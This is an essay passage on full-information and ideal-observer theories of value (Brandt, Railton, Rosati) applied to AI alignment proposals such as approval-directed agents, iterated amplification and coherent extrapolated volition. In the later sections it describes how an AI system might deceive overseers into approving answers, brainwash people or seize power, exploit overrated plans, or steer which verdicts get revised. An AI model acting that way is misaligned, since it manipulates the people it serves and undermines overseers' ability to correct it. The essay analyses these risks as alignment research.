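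In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt replaced the imaginary observer with the person herself. He thought that we can use facts and logic to criticise a desire only by showing what it would be if they had influenced it as much as possible. Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* quotes his procedure, in which the person confronts a desire with relevant information by representing that information repeatedly, vividly and at an appropriate time. Brandt called this "cognitive psychotherapy". It excludes evaluative language, rewards and anyone's prestige, because these could introduce values. For Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive the procedure or result from it.

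In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) appeals to advice instead. He imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, along with perfect reasoning about how to achieve his ends. This improved person, A+, then says what he would want A to want if he were in A's position. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make this worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

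A+ gives advice because what he wants for himself may not show what is good for A. For example, A+ doesn't want more information because he already has it all, but he might want A to look for some. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?*, a 2007 essay, explains that Railton designed his account to avoid this kind of mistake, in which the imagined change alters what it is meant to reveal.

| | Whose reaction counts | What the judge knows | What the reaction settles |
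|---|---|---|---|
| Firth | Any impartial observer | Every non-moral fact | Whether an act is right |
| Brandt | The person herself, after the procedure | Established facts that bear on the desire | Whether a desire is rational |
| Railton | An informed version of the person, advising the actual one | Everything about the person and his circumstances | What is good for that person |

Only Firth's account is directly about moral verdicts. Brandt's and Railton's accounts need a further step to reach morality. Brandt asks which moral code fully rational people would support for their society, and Railton asks what would best serve everyone's informed interests, counted equally. Railton accepts that something repulsive could be good for a given person, but says we can still object to it on moral grounds.

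As Murphy (1999) points out, Brandt requires knowledge only of established facts, while Railton requires full information. Suppose the doctor's treatment works nine times in ten. An observer who knows only the established facts would score telling the brother at +1.5. An observer who knows everything also knows whether the treatment will work for this particular brother, so her score is +2 if it will and −3 if it won't. One time in ten, she would reject a decision that was sensible given everything the doctor could have known. Designers who want a system to learn informed verdicts therefore have to specify whether the judge should know the odds or the result.

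### Could one person take it all in?

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that we can't define a person's well-being by what she would prefer if she were fully informed. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) attacks the idea of a "birds-eye point of view" from which someone could survey all her possible lives, including what each would be like to live.

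In a review of Rosati's article, Norlin (1995) illustrates the problem by comparing the choice of an ice cream flavour with the choice of how to live. Someone who chooses liquorice over peach keeps the same tastes afterwards. But someone who decides whether to be attentive to other people or stubbornly ignore their feelings is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. Most people could fully appreciate either life only if they were already a certain sort of person. A judge who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference.

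Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a judge is hard to imagine, and that her argument doesn't affect more modest accounts. For example, we could define an informed person as someone who knows everything she is capable of knowing. Rosati herself describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

The objection is also weaker when the judge assesses one act rather than a whole life. In the doctor's case, the judge needs to understand a patient who feels betrayed and a brother who may die, and many people can imagine both reasonably well. The dam case is harder, because the judge would have to appreciate what the village means to families who have always lived there and what cheap electricity would mean to people who have never had it.

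### Order, repetition and wording

Railton suggests that we might work out what A+ would want by adding facts one at a time, since we know fairly well how a single fact would change someone's desires. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. But Railton admits in a footnote that this works only if the order of the facts doesn't affect the final result, which he calls a big "if". Experiments have found that order has a small effect even with two facts.

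Suppose the treatment works 60% of the time, so the observer's score is 0. She then hears from a family that lost a brother and from a patient whose doctor betrayed a confidence. The first account she hears moves her score by 1 point, and the second moves it by half a point because she has already begun to take a side. If the family speaks first, her score ends at 0 + 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and she approves. If the patient speaks first, it ends at −0.5, and she disapproves. She hears the same two accounts in both cases, so there is no single verdict she would give if she knew everything.

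Researchers could check for this by giving different groups the facts in different orders, but they could test only a sample of the possible orders, because ten facts can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways. If the verdict depended on the order, they could report that informed people might reasonably reach different verdicts. Railton similarly thinks A+ might find several sets of wants equally good for A.

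Repetition causes a different problem for Brandt. Someone who pictures a drowned village a hundred times may end up feeling less about it, although she has learned nothing that makes the drowning matter less. The first few times could also upset her so much that she can't think about anything else. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* argues that Brandt's procedure is vulnerable to deconditioning, in which repeated exposure wears a desire away. Brandt replied that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated self-stimulation "would actually diminish it". The book objects that this is still a claim about what would happen in an imagined situation. Its chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* also argues that he confuses conditioning with reasoning.

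Sennett points out the opposite failure, that some desires persist no matter how many facts a person learns. Brandt accepted that a desire counts as rational if it was learned so firmly in childhood that nothing can extinguish it. By that standard, an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his job and family may have a rational desire to drink. A childhood prejudice could persist in the same way. A verdict may therefore rest on something other than good judgement even if no further fact would change it.

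The wording of the facts can matter too. "Works nine times in ten" and "fails one time in ten" give the same information but may affect a judge differently. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, raised this problem for Brandt, whose theory needs some ideally vivid way to present the facts. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, thinks Railton's theory handles the problem better but would still give up the whole approach.

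### Why listen to the informed self?

Even if we knew what an informed version of someone would want, the actual person might not care. Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. But the informed self may need emotional capacities that the actual person lacks, and so may come to care about different things. Norlin describes someone who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how this makes them feel, her informed self would have to empathise with them, and might then want her to stop. If she has no empathy, she may care no more about this advice than someone who hates chocolate would care about the wishes of an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self.

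Railton thinks people usually would care what their informed selves would want. Someone who wonders whether she should want something often suspects that she knows too little. If she learned that her informed self would want her not to want it, her doubts would grow. He presents this as a fact about psychology and does not claim that reason requires her to change her mind. Norlin also treats the question as one about what real people would care about. Rosati objects that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, although her ideals may conflict with them. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that her ideals are among her motives.

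The objection is weaker for moral verdicts than for a person's own good, because we don't usually think cruelty is acceptable in people who lack empathy. Railton describes a knave who agrees that his attitude is unjust and asks, "But what is that to me?" The knave understands justice but doesn't care about it.

But the objection is harder to dismiss when a system is supposed to learn a particular person's values. If designers correct only the observer's belief about the treatment, her score rises to +1.5 and still reflects her own values. If they also let complete and vivid knowledge change her weights, the score may be anything, and they need a further reason to prefer the new weights to her current ones. Correcting only the belief leaves her prejudices in place too, so the result is her own informed verdict, but not necessarily a good one.

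### Approval-directed agents

These arguments matter for AI because people can be mistaken in what they do and believe, so learning from their existing choices can't by itself make a system ethical, as Gabriel points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He lists ideal preferences among the things an AI system could follow instead, along with instructions, intentions, interests and values.

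In the 2010s, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Such a system estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if the overseer considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer rates only a few actions, and the system learns to predict the other ratings. To improve the overseer's judgement, Christiano suggested having them work with several copies of the current system, each handling part of the problem. Training would then produce a new system that could give the same answers alone, and the process could start again. He called this iterated distillation and amplification.

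Christiano thought such a system could tolerate some errors, because even a crude model of people is enough to predict that they would disapprove of being killed. The system also only has to estimate whether the overseer would approve of its next action, which is easier than estimating what the overseer would want for the whole future.

An overseer can consider an action at length and still be uninformed about it. If he believes the heart treatment works half the time, he could think for a year without discovering the true figure. He has to be able to look it up or ask an assistant he has good reason to trust.

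The ratings are also only predictions, and searching for the highest one tends to find plans that were rated too highly. Suppose the system wrongly gives one harmful plan in a thousand a top rating, and its errors are independent. If it considers one harmful plan, it will almost certainly avoid this mistake. If it considers 1,000, the chance of at least one such mistake is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. In *Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice collects doubts of this kind, including the complaint that an approval-maximiser still chooses whatever scores highest. A defender can reply that an overseer would disapprove of such a search, but then someone has to specify what the system should do instead.

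Approval of actions has one advantage over the standards that Carroll and colleagues compared. The initial-view standard ruled out telling the woman about the farms because it scored her later dinners by her uninformed view. But if the assistant asked her whether to give her accurate facts about her food, she might well say yes, because people can approve of learning something without knowing what they will learn. She could also reject flattery in advance, even if it would please her later.

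### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a much more ambitious target, coherent extrapolated volition. A system would work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where these wishes agreed, and Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier to block agreement than to create it.

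The system would have to predict these improved people's responses from a model of human minds, so it would face all the problems of order, wording and vividness at once, for everyone. It would also have to predict how people would influence one another as they grew up together, and some of that influence might spread without improving anyone's knowledge. Firth's observer is impartial by definition, but these people would become impartial only if their wishes led them to.

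The system might find little agreement. In the kidney survey, people still disagreed widely when they all assumed that payment would meet the whole need. The survey can't show whether they would agree if they had also thought faster and grown up further together, but it gives no reason to expect shared facts alone to produce agreement. Doing nothing when people disagree isn't neutral. If informed people were split over the doctor's decision, a system that did nothing would leave the brother unwarned.

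Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems designed like the human brain, writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) that he doesn't know how to make a complicated idea, such as what an idealised version of us would want, the goal of such a system. He thinks simpler goals based on approval would go wrong. A system whose goal was for people to be pleased with its answer soon would try to convince them the answer was right, whether or not it was. One whose goal was for them to be pleased in the long run might seize power and brainwash them.

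Byrnes's earlier essay *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) casts doubt on extrapolating from the people we wish we were. He argues that the desires people endorse in themselves are mostly those that would impress their friends and the people they admire. If he is right, extrapolation could give different results for two people with the same values and the same facts because they admire different people. His account relies on a proposed brain mechanism he calls Approval Reward, whose details he presents as a hypothesis.

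### The overseer in the system's head

Byrnes returned to Christiano's proposal in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). He doubts that iterated distillation and amplification would work but wants to keep the idea of approval. Following the researcher Abram Demski, he contrasts a system that tries to get a good evaluation later with one that evaluates its plans by the overseer's current judgement. The first has a reason to brainwash the overseer, while the second would usually reject that plan because the overseer disapproves of it now.

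Byrnes gives the example of Alex, who admires an honest man called Hugh and takes pride in being honest himself. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking well of him. But when Alex considers doing this, he imagines what Hugh would think of the trick, and the imagined Hugh is appalled. Byrnes suggests that something similar might be possible in a brain-like AI system.

No human could check millions of plans, so the system would need a learned model of the overseer, which may come to differ from the real person. The model would also be limited by what the overseer knows. If the system proposes an experiment using concepts the overseer has never heard of, the overseer won't know whether to approve, and an accurate model would reproduce that uncertainty. In the doctor's case, an accurate model of an observer who thinks the treatment works half the time would predict that the observer disapproves of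 telling the brother.

A reader of the essay asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted from what is actually good. Byrnes says he has no complete plan and doesn't know how to solve these problems. The example of Alex shows that imagined approval can restrain someone who could get away with deception, but it doesn't show that the imagined judge is well informed.

### A more modest target

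Designers could instead give judges the best information that is practical to provide, record what the judges were told, and keep their verdicts open to revision. This is close to Rosati's ordinary optimal conditions and doesn't require modeling an all-knowing person. In the doctor's case, the record would include the stated success rate and its source, how the patient's distress was described, the order of the facts, and whether anyone mentioned the effect on other patients' trust. It should also include what the judge believed after reading, since people often doubt what researchers tell them.

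Suppose designers collect 1,000 verdicts on medical confidentiality, 200 of them from judges who read that the treatment works nine times in ten. A better trial then finds that it works half the time. Because the designers recorded what each judge read, they can find those 200 verdicts and check them, which they could not do with ratings alone. An observer with a rule weight of 2 should go from +1.5 to −0.5 and withdraw her approval. The designers can then ask her to assume the old figure. If she accepts the assumption and approves again, the new figure probably explains her change. If she still disapproves, something else has changed, perhaps her values.

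Railton's own theory suggests that we can often do without the imaginary adviser. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because he is dehydrated, which is also why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. A doctor can find out that Lonnie is dehydrated without simulating Lonnie-Plus. Railton adds a second traveller, Tad, who is in the same state but wants clear fluids. Tad drinks them and recovers, while Lonnie stays listless. Comparing the two gives us evidence about what is good for Lonnie. No such comparison could show how much breaking a confidence matters, so a moral verdict still needs a judge.

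The modest approach has weaknesses. Someone has to choose what the judges read, and a consequence that nobody thought of will be missing from every record. Showing the judges results as well as forecasts would catch some omissions but would bring the risks of hindsight feedback. A learning system could also gain from revision by prompting people to reconsider only the verdicts that count against it, so people outside the system should decide when to reopen a verdict. Changing the record will do nothing until they retrain or correct the system that learned from it.

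Some decisions can't wait for better evidence. If the doctor stays silent, the brother may die before the trial's results come in, but once the doctor has told him, a better trial can't restore the patient's confidence. Designers could ask for more evidence and more judges before a system takes an irreversible step, but they would have to count any harm from the delay among the consequences.
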